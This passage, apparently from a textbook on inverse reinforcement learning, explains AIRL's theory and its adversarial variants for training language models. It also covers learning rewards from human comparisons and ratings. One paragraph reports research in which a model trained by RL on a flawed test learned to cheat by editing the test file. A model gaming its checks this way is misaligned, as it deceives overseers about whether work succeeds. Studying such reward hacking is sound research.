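The three-state world confirms it. With γ = 0.5, the values of f are the logarithms of the entropy-regularised expert's action probabilities, which for "right" were 54%, 67% and 63%. In each state, g(s) and h(s) are the same for both buttons, so the difference between the two values of f must equal γ times the difference in h between the states that the buttons lead to. From Left, for example, the buttons lead to Middle and Left, and the values of f differ by 0.16, so h must be 0.32 higher in Middle. Setting h to 0 in Left gives:

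| State | f for "right" | f for "left" | h | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.62 | −0.78 | 0 | −0.78 |
| Middle | −0.41 | −1.09 | 0.32 | −0.78 |
| Right | −0.46 | −0.99 | 1.38 | 0.22 |

Each value of g is 0.78 below the true reward, so the ranking of policies is the same under both. An agent that plans with g after the button swap will go to Right.

This works only because g can't depend on the action. If it could, for any h there would be a g that gives the same f, as Kang shows in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). Training the classifier would then not favour the true reward over the advantage.

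### The training loop

AIRL begins with the expert's demonstrations, an untrained policy and untrained networks for g and h. It then repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its moves, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.
2. For each of these moves and each of the expert's, compute f from g and h, look up the policy's probability of the action, and combine them to get D.
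3. Adjust g and h so that D is higher for the expert's moves and lower for the learner's. This is logistic regression, a standard way to train a classifier.
4. Give each of the learner's moves the reward log D − log(1 − D).
5. Improve the policy a little with any RL algorithm that suits the task.

When training ends, g is the inferred reward. Using it in a new environment means discarding h and the old policy and training a new policy on g.

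The loop doesn't need a model of the dynamics, because it computes h(s′) from the state that actually came next. It also doesn't solve a complete RL problem for every candidate reward, since it updates the policy only slightly each time. But the learner must be able to act in the environment, so recordings of the expert alone aren't enough.

A reward trained only to correct the latest policy can also stop penalising the mistakes of earlier policies. A new agent trained from scratch on that reward may then repeat those mistakes. Fu and colleagues reduce this problem by training the discriminator on the learner's moves from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

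### What the theorems guarantee

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all the dynamics in question. Their theorem about AIRL says that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and is therefore disentangled for all dynamics, if the following conditions hold:

- The expert is entropy-regularised, and the learner uses the same discount factor.
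- The true reward depends only on the current state.
- g also depends only on the current state.
- The dynamics are deterministic.
- All states are linked.
- Training reaches the optimum, where f equals the expert's advantage.

Two states are linked if some state, possibly one of the two, can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C.

A chessboard on which the agent must move one square up, down or sideways at every step fails this condition. Every move takes the agent to a square of the other colour, so no white square is linked to a black one. Adding 1 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 1/γ from that of every black square would not change the best behaviour, because the changes cancel over each pair of moves. Letting the agent stay where it is links all the squares. Fu and colleagues suggest the same remedy for other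 environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

The proof sets the two expressions for the advantage equal:

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Collecting the terms in s′ on one side shows that V(s′) − h(s′) depends only on s, so it must be the same for every state that can follow s. If all states are linked, V and h must differ by a constant, and so must r and g.

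Fu and colleagues also prove two results that apply to any IRL method. First, if the true reward is state-only and all states are linked, any state-only reward that explains the expert's policy is disentangled for all dynamics. Conversely, if the true reward is state-only, any reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only too. They prove the converse with an example much like the button swap.

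Some of the conditions can fail without causing problems. For example, if the expert's entropy bonus has a weight of 2 instead of 1, g is half the true reward plus a constant, which changes only the scale. An expert that never makes mistakes is more of a problem. Its probability of taking a bad action is 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so no finite f can be correct.

The condition that the true reward depends only on the state is more restrictive. People care about what an action uses up, such as effort and fuel, and a designer can include this in a state-only reward only by adding information about recent actions to the state. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how to check whether any state-only reward could explain a policy. Suppose an expert in the three-state world presses "right" 73% of the time in both Left and Right.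 A state-only reward can explain this only if the expert presses "right" 88% of the time in Middle, where the choice is between the worst state and the best. If the expert presses it 73% of the time there too, no state-only reward fits exactly, and AIRL can find only an approximate fit.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for a wide class of models of the expert, behaviour under one set of dynamics can't guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies under another. This doesn't conflict with the theorems above, because those theorems restrict the reward to depend only on the state, while Skalse and Abate also let it depend on the action and the next state. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves, as the button swap illustrated, that when rewards depend on state and action, recovering the reward up to shaping isn't enough in a new environment.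 AIRL's guarantee therefore comes from its assumptions about the reward, and adversarial training is only a way to compute that reward.

Random dynamics cause a different problem. Suppose pressing "right" in Middle usually leads to Right but sometimes leads to Left. The expert's probability of pressing "right" is the same whichever outcome follows, so at the optimum f must be the same too. But f includes γh(s′), which differs between the two outcomes unless h is equal in Left and Right. If h is equal there, f has the same value for both buttons in Middle. Fu and colleagues treat f in such environments as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. Kang points out that there may then be no g and h that reach the exact optimum, a problem that comes before the question of whether g is the true reward.

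### Are linked states enough?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to the condition that states be linked. Suppose that the learned reward differs from the true one by an error b(s). If both rewards explain the expert's policy, there must be a potential Φ such that, for every action a,

b(s) = γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Zhang and colleagues average this equation over the expert's actions. In matrix form, the result is (γP − I)Φ = b, where P contains the average probability of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy. They conclude that AIRL recovers the reward, as γ approaches 1, if the rank of P − I is one less than the number of states. (The rank is the number of independent equations that the matrix represents.) Their counterexample to linked states has three states, with these average probabilities:

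| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three states are linked, because B can lead to any of them. But the rows of P − I for A and C contain only zeros, so the rank is 1 instead of the required 2. The potential Φ = (0, 1, 2) solves (P − I)Φ = 0 although it isn't constant.

Whether an observer can recover the reward in this example depends on what each action does, which the table doesn't show. Suppose B has three buttons, and consider two cases that can produce the same table. In the first, each button reliably leads to a different state. The expert's choices in B then reveal how it values all three states, and the observer can recover the reward even though the rank condition fails. In the second, every button leads to a random state, so the choices reveal nothing, and linked states are not enough to recover the reward.

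So the objection is right about random dynamics, but the rank condition doesn't fix the problem. Its proof covers only the case b = 0, in which the learned reward has no error. For any γ below 1, the averaged equation has a solution Φ for every possible error b, so it doesn't rule out any of them.

Cao and colleagues show with an example that neither condition is sufficient. The expert has only one action in each state, and that action can lead to any state. All the states are linked and the rank condition holds, but the expert's behaviour reveals nothing about its reward because it never has a choice.

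An observer learns about the reward from the differences between actions, and averaging over actions discards those differences. Cao and colleagues had already proved an exact condition that keeps them. It is equivalent to Kang's condition, mentioned earlier, that only a constant potential gives every action in a state the same shaping term.

They also show that linked states are exactly the right condition in two cases. The first is deterministic dynamics, which Fu and colleagues assume in their theorem about AIRL. The second is random dynamics in which each state has as many independent actions as it has possible next states. Fu and colleagues' more general theorem about state-only rewards assumes neither, so it needs an extra condition when the dynamics are random.

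In a follow-up, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) call the rank condition necessary and sufficient, and argue that large environments almost always satisfy it. They model unknown dynamics as a random matrix in which any state can lead directly to any other, and prove that P − I then has the required rank with high probability. They extend the result to environments with a limited number of obstacles, and conclude that poor reward transfer is caused by the RL algorithm used inside AIRL, not by AIRL itself.

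The RL algorithm may well matter, but this argument doesn't rule out the other explanation. In a maze or robot task, a state usually leads directly to only a few others, unlike in the random matrices. The one-action example also shows that the reward may be impossible to recover even when the rank condition holds. A designer can learn more by checking whether actions have predictable effects and whether the agent can stay where it is.

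## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: what the experiments show

### The original tests

Fu and colleagues tested whether the reward AIRL learned would still work after the environment changed. In each test, they trained an expert by ordinary RL on a known reward, then gave AIRL only the expert's demonstrations.

The smallest tests used randomly generated worlds with 16 states and four actions, where any action in one particular state earned a reward of 1 and actions in all other states earned 0. When the learned reward could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When it could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered the advantage, as the theory predicts. Under new dynamics, a policy trained on the advantage did barely better than one that chose actions at random.

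In a simulated maze, the route to the goal went round the left of a wall during training and round the right in the test. Only policies trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The policy that GAIL learned in the original maze scored −29.9 (higher is better). Policies trained on rewards from the earlier whole-trajectory method did worse, at −40.2 and −41.8.

The hardest test used a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. Fu and colleagues inferred a reward from an ant that could run normally, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3, with the ant turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs. GAIL's old policy scored −58.8 and made no progress. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, more than twice the score with AIRL's reward.

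AIRL and GAIL performed about equally when nothing changed between training and test. On the ordinary ant, AIRL scored 1,239 and GAIL scored 1,359. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1,840 and GAIL scored 1,643. But AIRL got these scores with a reward that could depend on the action. The state-only version, which is the one that transfers, scored only 892 on the half-cheetah.

### Criticisms and replies

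Between 2018 and 2022, several groups used AIRL as a baseline for their own methods and reported that it imitated experts poorly and that its rewards transferred poorly. Zhang and colleagues replied to both complaints in 2024 by changing the RL algorithm inside the training loop.

To improve imitation, one version of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience as well as new attempts and adds an entropy bonus. It also updated the policy several times for each discriminator update, to keep the discriminator from overfitting. On four simulated movement tasks, this version performed almost as well as the expert and learned faster than a version with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's attempts.

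Inferring the reward with SAC made transfer worse. Zhang and colleagues tested five transfers, three between mazes and two from the ordinary ant to one with disabled or double-length legs. Rewards inferred with SAC led to poor policies. When they inferred the reward with PPO and then trained the new policy with SAC, the results came close to those from training on the true reward.

They prove that SAC's entropy bonus can make the learned reward depend partly on the expert's policy, and therefore on the old dynamics. The proof assumes that the learner has an entropy bonus and the expert doesn't, whereas AIRL's theory assumes that the expert has one too. The bonus could also do harm in a simpler way, because the reward that AIRL gives the policy, f − log π, already contains an entropy bonus of weight 1, and SAC adds a second. In the earlier example of an expert who presses "right" 73% of the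 time, a second bonus of weight 1 would make the learner settle on pressing it 62% of the time.

In their follow-up, Zhang and colleagues instead blame the stored experience, which makes the updates noisier because it comes from earlier policies. SAC uses both stored experience and an entropy bonus, so comparing it with PPO can't show which of them makes the inferred reward worse. TD3 uses stored experience without an entropy bonus and might have separated the two effects, but Zhang and colleagues ran into vanishing gradients when they used it for imitation. Their results still support the advice to infer the reward with PPO and then train on it with SAC.

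### Writing as a decision process

In 2025 and 2026, several groups applied adversarial IRL to language models. Developers often train these models by RL with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Verifiers exist for arithmetic and for code with tests, but not for essays or research plans. There are, however, plenty of good essays and research plans to learn from. Models usually learn from such examples by supervised fine-tuning, which makes the expert's text more probable. This is behavioural cloning for language models, and it has the same weakness once the model departs from the expert's examples.

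A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the dynamics add the token to the text. These dynamics are deterministic, as AIRL's theorem requires, but they don't meet its condition that all states be linked. A text can be reached only from the same text without its last token, so two texts are linked only if they are identical except for their last token.

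AIRL's guarantee doesn't apply here, and none of the five methods below tries to separate the reward from a shaping term. This matters less for a language model than for a robot, because the dynamics of writing never change. A reusable reward for a language model is one that still works on new questions, or on text from a different model.

### Five ways to train the discriminator

The obvious way to train a discriminator is to label every expert text as positive and every text from the model as negative. The discriminator can then succeed by recognising the expert's style. For example, if the expert writes short paragraphs and the model writes bullet points, the discriminator can tell them apart by format without checking the arithmetic.

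For this reason, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) abandons the plain split. In its method, R-AIRL, a solution from the model counts as positive if its final answer agrees with the expert's, and as negative otherwise. The expert's solutions are positive, but copies with deliberate mistakes, such as a flipped sign or a wrong number, are negative. Both classes then contain both styles, so style is a much weaker clue to which class a solution belongs to.

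Fanconi and colleagues tested this choice with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model solved 31% after training with the plain split and 56% after training with labels based on agreement. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and to 0.54 with the deliberate mistakes added. With those mistakes, the reward's correlation with formatting was 0.11, down from 0.28.

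*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, which still uses a discriminator to tell the expert's answer from the model's, but shows it both answers side by side. Without the comparison, the discriminator can only guess once the model is as good as the expert, which makes the reward noisy. The discriminator reasons in writing, then picks one answer as the expert's or declares a tie. The model receives a reward of 1 if the discriminator picks the wrong answer and a smaller reward for a tie. The same language model writes the answers and acts as the discriminator.

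In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) return to the plain split between reference answers and the model's answers, and rely on a capable discriminator to find differences beyond style. They argue that once the model matches the reference answers in length, format and vocabulary, the discriminator can no longer use those cues and must find deeper differences. Their method, RAL, uses a separate discriminator, which can be larger than the model being trained. The discriminator is given only final answers, not the model's reasoning, and the reward is its probability that an answer comes from the reference set. RAL skips some of the discriminator's updates when it is already very accurate, so that it doesn't get too far ahead of the model.

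In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) use a verifier to check correctness. In their method, VARL, an answer that fails the verifier gets a reward of 0, and an answer that passes gets D, the discriminator's probability that it is a demonstration. AIRL's formula, log D − log(1 − D), would be a bad choice here because it is negative whenever D is below ½, so a correct answer that looked unlike a demonstration would get a lower reward than a wrong one.

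Another option is to limit the discriminator's inputs. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) does this in PARED, which reduces each response to eight numbers: its length, its mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products, so a person can read its coefficients. The demonstrations in the main experiments came from GPT-5.1, not from humans as the title suggests.

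| Method | What the expert supplies | Needs a verifier? |
|---|---|---|
| R-AIRL | Reasoning and final answers | No, but it must be able to compare final answers |
| RARO | Answers | No |
| RAL | Answers | No |
| VARL | Answers | Yes |
| PARED | Responses | No, but another model scores two of the features |

The "no" for R-AIRL is a little generous. If a maths problem has a single number as its answer and the expert is right, checking agreement with the expert is the same test that a verifier would run, because the demonstration already contains the correct answer.

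### How much the models improved

This table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the settings in which researchers compared an adversarial method with both supervised fine-tuning and RL with a verifier:

| Method and task | Model | Fine-tuning | Adversarial method | RL with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-AIRL, school maths (GSM8K) | Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| R-AIRL, questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 | 50.6 | 53.5 |
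| R-AIRL, questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| RARO, making 24 from four numbers (Countdown) | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| RARO, harder maths (DeepMath) | Qwen2.5 7B | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

Fanconi and colleagues tested three models on three sets of questions, and R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations. They counted the best of three versions of the reward each time, but the version with a single score at the end of each solution beat fine-tuning in the same seven. The gains were about 14 to 16 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. On the other two sets, Llama did worse than with fine-tuning, and the other models gained less than 3 points, with overlapping confidence intervals.

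Training was less stable with a dense reward, which scores every token, although it should help the model more by showing where a solution goes wrong. With dense rewards, Qwen2.5 7B solved only 38.4% of the GSM8K problems, far fewer than with fine-tuning, although a newer 4-billion-parameter model solved 89.6%. Fanconi and colleagues suggest that scoring every token amplifies the discriminator's mistakes. In some runs, the learned reward rose, or the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50%, without a lasting improvement in the answers. Accuracy near 50% is supposed to mean that the learner has matched the expert, so these runs would have looked successful to someone without an answer key.

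Without a separate answer key, RARO came within about 3 points of RL with a verifier on Countdown. On DeepMath, the gap was about 9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. The method depends on several precautions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 41.3% of the DeepMath problems with the full method, 38.6% without the option of a tie, and 36.9% without the side-by-side comparison. When Cai and colleagues removed the store of old answers that keeps the discriminator from forgetting earlier mistakes, the score fell to 35.4%, about the same as fine-tuning.

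Bou and colleagues report that RAL can match RL with a verifier. On multiplying four-digit numbers, discriminators with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were enough. On Countdown-Code, where the model must write an arithmetic expression into a small program, RAL with a 32-billion-parameter discriminator overtook the verifier-trained models after 4,000 training steps. RAL trained for longer than those models did, so this shows that a model can eventually learn the task from reference answers, but not that it can do so with as little training.

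VARL already has a verifier, and is designed to keep its benefits without its side effects. On a bug-fixing task, VARL raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 50% to 65%, about the same as RL with the verifier alone. The model trained with the verifier alone tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to. The model trained with VARL made edits about as small as those of human programmers.

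Wiliński and colleagues had another model compare each method's responses with those of the original model, leaving out ties. Fine-tuning alone won 79.0% of the comparisons, and PARED applied after fine-tuning won 85.8%. Maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores after fine-tuning won only 73.8%, so learning how the demonstrations combined the features helped. Without fine-tuning, however, PARED and the simple average were about equal, at 72.1% and 72.4%.

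### Quality or style?

In VARL's bug-fixing experiment, Damani and colleagues also trained a model on the discriminator's reward alone, without the verifier. The model learned to make small, human-looking edits, but its fixes were no more likely to work. This is direct evidence that the discriminator had learned how human fixes look rather than how to recognise correct code, since rewarding correct code would have made the fixes work more often.

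In story writing, a discriminator given whole stories relied heavily on their length, and the model's stories swung between long and short as it was trained to increase its reward. Damani and colleagues made training steadier by giving the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone, written by another model. The designers had to choose which properties to describe, so part of the reward still came from them.

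RAL's discriminator could teach multiplication while VARL's couldn't teach bug fixing, probably partly because the tasks differ. Each multiplication question has one right answer, and a product has almost no style, so the only reliable way to recognise the reference answer is to know the correct product. A bug fix offers many other clues, including its style. The size of the discriminator and the length of training also matter, as RAL's own results show, and nobody has yet run both methods on the bug-fixing task with equally large discriminators.

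Recognising style can be useful even when correctness is the goal. Damani and colleagues also used Countdown-Code, in which the model can cheat by editing the file that tests its answer. A model trained by RL on the flawed test alone learned to cheat. Starting from a fine-tuned model and penalising drift away from it still left the cheating rate above 96%. With VARL, cheating appeared early in training and then fell to about 1%, while the share of problems actually solved rose from 20% to 60%. Once cheating became common, it probably helped distinguish the model's answers from the demonstrations. VARL worked even though 10% of the demonstrations also cheated, but it presumably wouldn't have worked if most of them had.

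Open-ended writing has no answer key that would help separate quality from style. Cai and colleagues used RARO to train models on poems, then asked GPT-5 to compare the results with the experts' poems. The 7-billion-parameter model won 25.0% of the comparisons when trained with RARO and 5.9% when fine-tuned. GPT-5 was told to consider literary quality and whether the poem followed the prompt, so the gain probably reflects more than line length. But the result depends on one language model's judgements, and a model whose poems were as good as the experts' should win about half the time.

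For stories, VARL's "verifier" was a language model that compared each story with a human-written one. As measured by a different judge, VARL's win rate rose from 2% to 22%. RL using only the first judge's verdicts scored slightly higher, but over half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. The discriminator's sensitivity to style helped here because it kept the model from writing the same kind of story repeatedly.

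In its most practical test, RAL wrote abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from their titles alone. Human scientists and language models found RAL's abstracts harder to tell from real ones than abstracts by leading models. This is good evidence that RAL learned what grant abstracts are like. It doesn't show whether the proposed research would be worth funding, and training a discriminator to spot real abstracts wouldn't necessarily teach it to judge that.

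### A reusable reward, or only a good policy?

As with GAIL, a discriminator trained on the plain split stops rewarding a quality once the model matches the expert in it. This applies to RAL in theory and also to PARED's coefficients, because PARED refits them as the model changes. A coefficient near zero may therefore mean either that the expert is indifferent to a feature or that the model already matches the expert on it.

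R-AIRL is less exposed to this, because solutions with deliberate mistakes remain negative examples however good the model becomes. It also has the strongest evidence that the learned reward can be reused. Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each question and kept the one with the highest learned reward. This beat a random choice among the 16 in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the model that dense rewards had damaged, which rose from 38.4% to 55.7%, still well below the 85.8% that the same model reached with one score per solution.

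A better test of reuse is to apply a reward to another model's solutions. Fanconi and colleagues used rewards learned with Llama and Qwen3 models to choose among solutions from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model. All 18 combinations of reward and task improved on random choice by 1.9 to 13.0 points, including those in which the reward was learned from a different set of questions. A reward fitted only to the differences between one model and one expert would be unlikely to do this.

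They also planted a single error in correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in the dense reward. With Llama, the drop came within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. However, the planted errors were changed operators and numbers, much like the deliberate mistakes in the discriminator's training. The test therefore shows that the discriminator can locate familiar errors, but is weaker evidence that it can locate subtle ones.

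RARO's discriminator can also be reused, but to compare answers in pairs. Cai and colleagues used it to run knockout tournaments between the model's answers. With 16 answers per question, accuracy on DeepMath rose from 41.3% to 53.6% for the smallest model and from 49.1% to 57.9% for the 3-billion-parameter one. The discriminator isn't quite a reward function, because it doesn't score answers individually. Cai and colleagues leave a more interpretable reward to future work.

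PARED produces the most readable reward, and its results show that recognising an expert is very different from recognising a good answer. The discriminator ranked demonstrations above the model's responses 91% of the time for children and 83% of the time for adults. But when Wiliński and colleagues used it to choose the best of 16 responses from one model, its choice beat a random one in only 58% of the comparisons that weren't ties. They suggest that the 16 responses were too similar for the choice to matter much.

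VARL produces a good policy, but its discriminator is the least suitable for separate use. The discriminator's score counts only for answers that pass the verifier, so it needs to be trained only on those answers, and that training doesn't teach it to give wrong answers a low score.

### Supervised fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning seems to produce a policy and no reward at all, and Fanconi and colleagues count this among its weaknesses. But a formula that Cai and colleagues use in deriving RARO leads to a different view. RL for language models usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model π₀. The best policy for a reward r(q, a), which scores answer a to question q, is then

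π(a | q) = π₀(a | q) e^(r(q, a)/β) / Z(q)

where Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the maximum entropy model with the starting model's habits in place of an even spread. Cai and colleagues look for the reward that makes the expert's answers most probable under this policy. Fine-tuning also makes the expert's answers as probable as possible, but it adjusts the policy directly.

The two searches are the same if the reward can be any function. Solving the formula for r gives

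r(q, a) = β log(π(a | q)/π₀(a | q)) + a number that depends only on the question

Every policy that gives nonzero probability to the same answers as π₀ is the best policy for some reward, so finding the most likely reward amounts to finding the most likely policy. Supervised fine-tuning is therefore a form of maximum entropy IRL. Its reward for an answer is the amount by which fine-tuning raised the answer's log-probability.

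Suppose a model initially chooses each of two answers half the time, and fine-tuning on an expert's choices changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%. With β = 1, the rewards are log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62. AIRL's discriminator gave the same rewards to a learner that pressed "right" half the time when the expert pressed it 73% of the time.

RARO uses RL, a less direct method, because its model reasons before it answers. The probability of an answer is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, which is infeasible to compute. Cai and colleagues avoid the sum by sampling the model's answers and training a discriminator on them.

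Like AIRL's advantage, the reward implicit in a fine-tuned model is flawed because it is a copy of the policy. If fine-tuning has made a bad answer more probable, the reward for that answer is high, and training on the reward only reproduces the mistake. An adversarial method can detect the mistake because it samples what the model actually writes and compares it with the expert's work. PARED also prevents the reward from copying the policy exactly by letting it depend on only eight features.

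Fanconi and colleagues ranked solutions from a fine-tuned model in two ways: by the model's own log-probability, which is close to the hidden reward, and by R-AIRL's reward. Ranking by R-AIRL's reward picked better solutions when there were only a few. With more solutions, a majority vote weighted by that reward worked best. The improvement can't be attributed entirely to adversarial training, because R-AIRL's discriminator was also trained on wrong answers labelled as wrong, while the fine-tuned model was trained only on the expert's solutions.

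## Learning from what people judge instead of what they do

People can often judge work that they couldn't have produced. A listener who has never held a violin can hear that one performance is better than another. Such judgements are evidence about what people value, just as behaviour is. The machine artist model, a proposal for an art-generating system, relies on aesthetic feedback, which is the judgements artists or audiences give by choosing between works, rating them or commenting on them.

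### Comparisons, ratings and comments

The simplest question is which of two works is better. The standard model of the answer is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each work a utility u and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

If an artist prefers A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference in utility is log(73/27), or about 1. Maximum entropy IRL gives the same difference for the driver who took route A on 73 of 100 trips, because the formulas are identical when there are only two options. In both cases, the choices determine only the difference between the two utilities.

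Ratings are quicker to collect, but people use rating scales differently. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a judge forms a noisy impression of the utility and reports the band of the scale into which it falls. The boundaries between bands needn't be evenly spaced. Suppose two artists both give a picture a utility of 1, but one awards at least four stars when their impression is above 0 and the other only when it is above 2. Under this model, the first gives the picture at least four stars 73% of the time and the second 27%. A learner that took the stars at face value would wrongly infer that the artists value the picture differently, when only their use of the scale differs. The same problem arises if one artist becomes stricter during an afternoon.

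A comment can cover many works. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) models a description as a score for a set of features instead of for a single example. "The reds are too strong" would then lower the utility of every picture with strong reds, but a person or program has to identify those pictures.

### One formula for doing and judging

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put behaviour and judgement into one framework. They treat each piece of evidence as a choice c from a set of options C. A grounding function ψ translates each option into something that has a reward, such as a trajectory. The person then chooses with probability

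P(c | r, C) = e^(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ e^(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. Here r is the total reward of a trajectory, averaged if an option stands for several, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The kinds of evidence differ only in C and ψ:

| Evidence | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two works on show | The work itself |
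| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | The trajectory itself |
| Comment or instruction | Everything the person might have said | All the behaviour that fits the words |
| Praise or criticism | Praise, criticism | For praise, what the system did; for criticism, what the person had expected |
| Switching a robot off | Switching it off, doing nothing | Stopping there; carrying on |

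With β = 1, the first row gives the Bradley–Terry model, and the second gives maximum entropy IRL for a world without randomness. If the pieces of evidence are independent, a learner can combine them by multiplying their probabilities.

The framework also corrects some overly literal readings. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. People also praise and criticise relative to what they expected, so a teacher may praise a beginner's drawing but criticise the same drawing by a professional.

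The learner knows exactly which options a person had in a comparison, but has to guess them in a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse. Suppose a painter works in flat colours because they never learned to model light and shade. An observer who assumes they could have painted either way will infer that the painter prefers flatness, but the painter might well choose the shaded version if shown both side by side.

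### What a demonstrator can't show and a judge doesn't see

Skill limits what people can demonstrate, but to judge work they need only recognise when it is good. A painter with a tremor can't record a steady line, and nobody can easily demonstrate how a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape should move.

A judge can also assess failures. Skilled painters rarely muddy a wash, so recordings of them contain little information about how bad that would be. A researcher can make a muddy wash and ask a painter to judge it. Similarly, when every recording of the three-state world began in Middle, the observer couldn't determine the reward in Left. Asking the expert to compare a moment in Left with a moment in Middle would provide information about that reward without the expert ever having to go to Left.

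But judges can evaluate only what they are shown. If a system produces only blue pictures, feedback on them won't reveal what the judge thinks of red. In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues found that the learner's choice of what to show the judge can even affect how often the judge is wrong. Their program repeatedly picked two solutions for a simulated judge to compare. When it underestimated the judge's competence, it learned more slowly and offered less useful pairs, and the judge then made more mistakes.

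Comparisons also yield information slowly. Each has two possible answers, so singling out one picture among a million takes at least 20 comparisons, whereas a painter can just paint the picture. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative evidence to request at first, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

### How much ambiguity each source leaves

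*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what would remain unknown about the reward if the learner had unlimited data and a correct model of the person. Its rewards can depend on the state, the action and the next state. In the table, "noisy" means that mistakes follow the exponential formula with a known β.

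| Evidence | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| A perfect expert's policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A noisy expert's policy | Shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible next states |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only the rewards of moves that can't happen |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping whose potential is the same in every starting state, and the rewards of moves that never come up |
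| Error-free comparisons of clips | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments much more |

In the three-state world, no recording from the original wiring could separate the original reward from the shaped one that failed after the button swap. Judgements of clips can separate them. Suppose a noisy judge with β = 1 compares two one-step clips, one in which the agent presses "right" in Right and one in which it presses "right" in Left. Under the original reward the clips are worth 1 and 0, so the judge prefers the first 73% of the time. Under the shaped reward both are worth 0, so the judge chooses each half the time.

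Judgements of complete runs reveal less about the reward. From Left, always pressing "right" beats always pressing "left" by 0.5 under either reward, so someone judging whole runs that start there would give the same answers under both. Judging a finished painting is judging a complete run that began with a blank canvas. The judgement is evidence about the painting's utility, but it doesn't show how much credit each stroke deserves.

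Noise helps with judges as it did with experts, because an error-free judge reveals only the order of the options. This explains the last row of the table. Suppose an artist ranks a masterpiece above a decent picture, and a decent picture above a ruined sheet. A risky technique produces the masterpiece half the time and ruins the sheet otherwise, while a safe one always produces the decent picture. If the utilities are 10, 1 and 0, the risky technique is better, because it averages 5 against 1. If they are 10, 8 and 0, the safe technique is better, although the artist's ranking is the same. Skalse and colleagues conclude that error-free comparisons may not be enough to find the best policy when the dynamics are random, although most of the other sources they studied are enough as long as the environment stays the same.

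If a noisy judge's errors follow the assumed formula, the learner can use them to estimate the sizes of the differences between works, but large differences are hard to measure this way. With β = 1, a difference of 10 produces about one wrong answer in 22,000, so in practice the learner would also need comparisons with works of intermediate quality.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that if each of two data sources rules out some rewards that the other allows, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either alone. They add that in a single environment most data sources leave similar kinds of ambiguity.

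### Learning a painter's brush strokes

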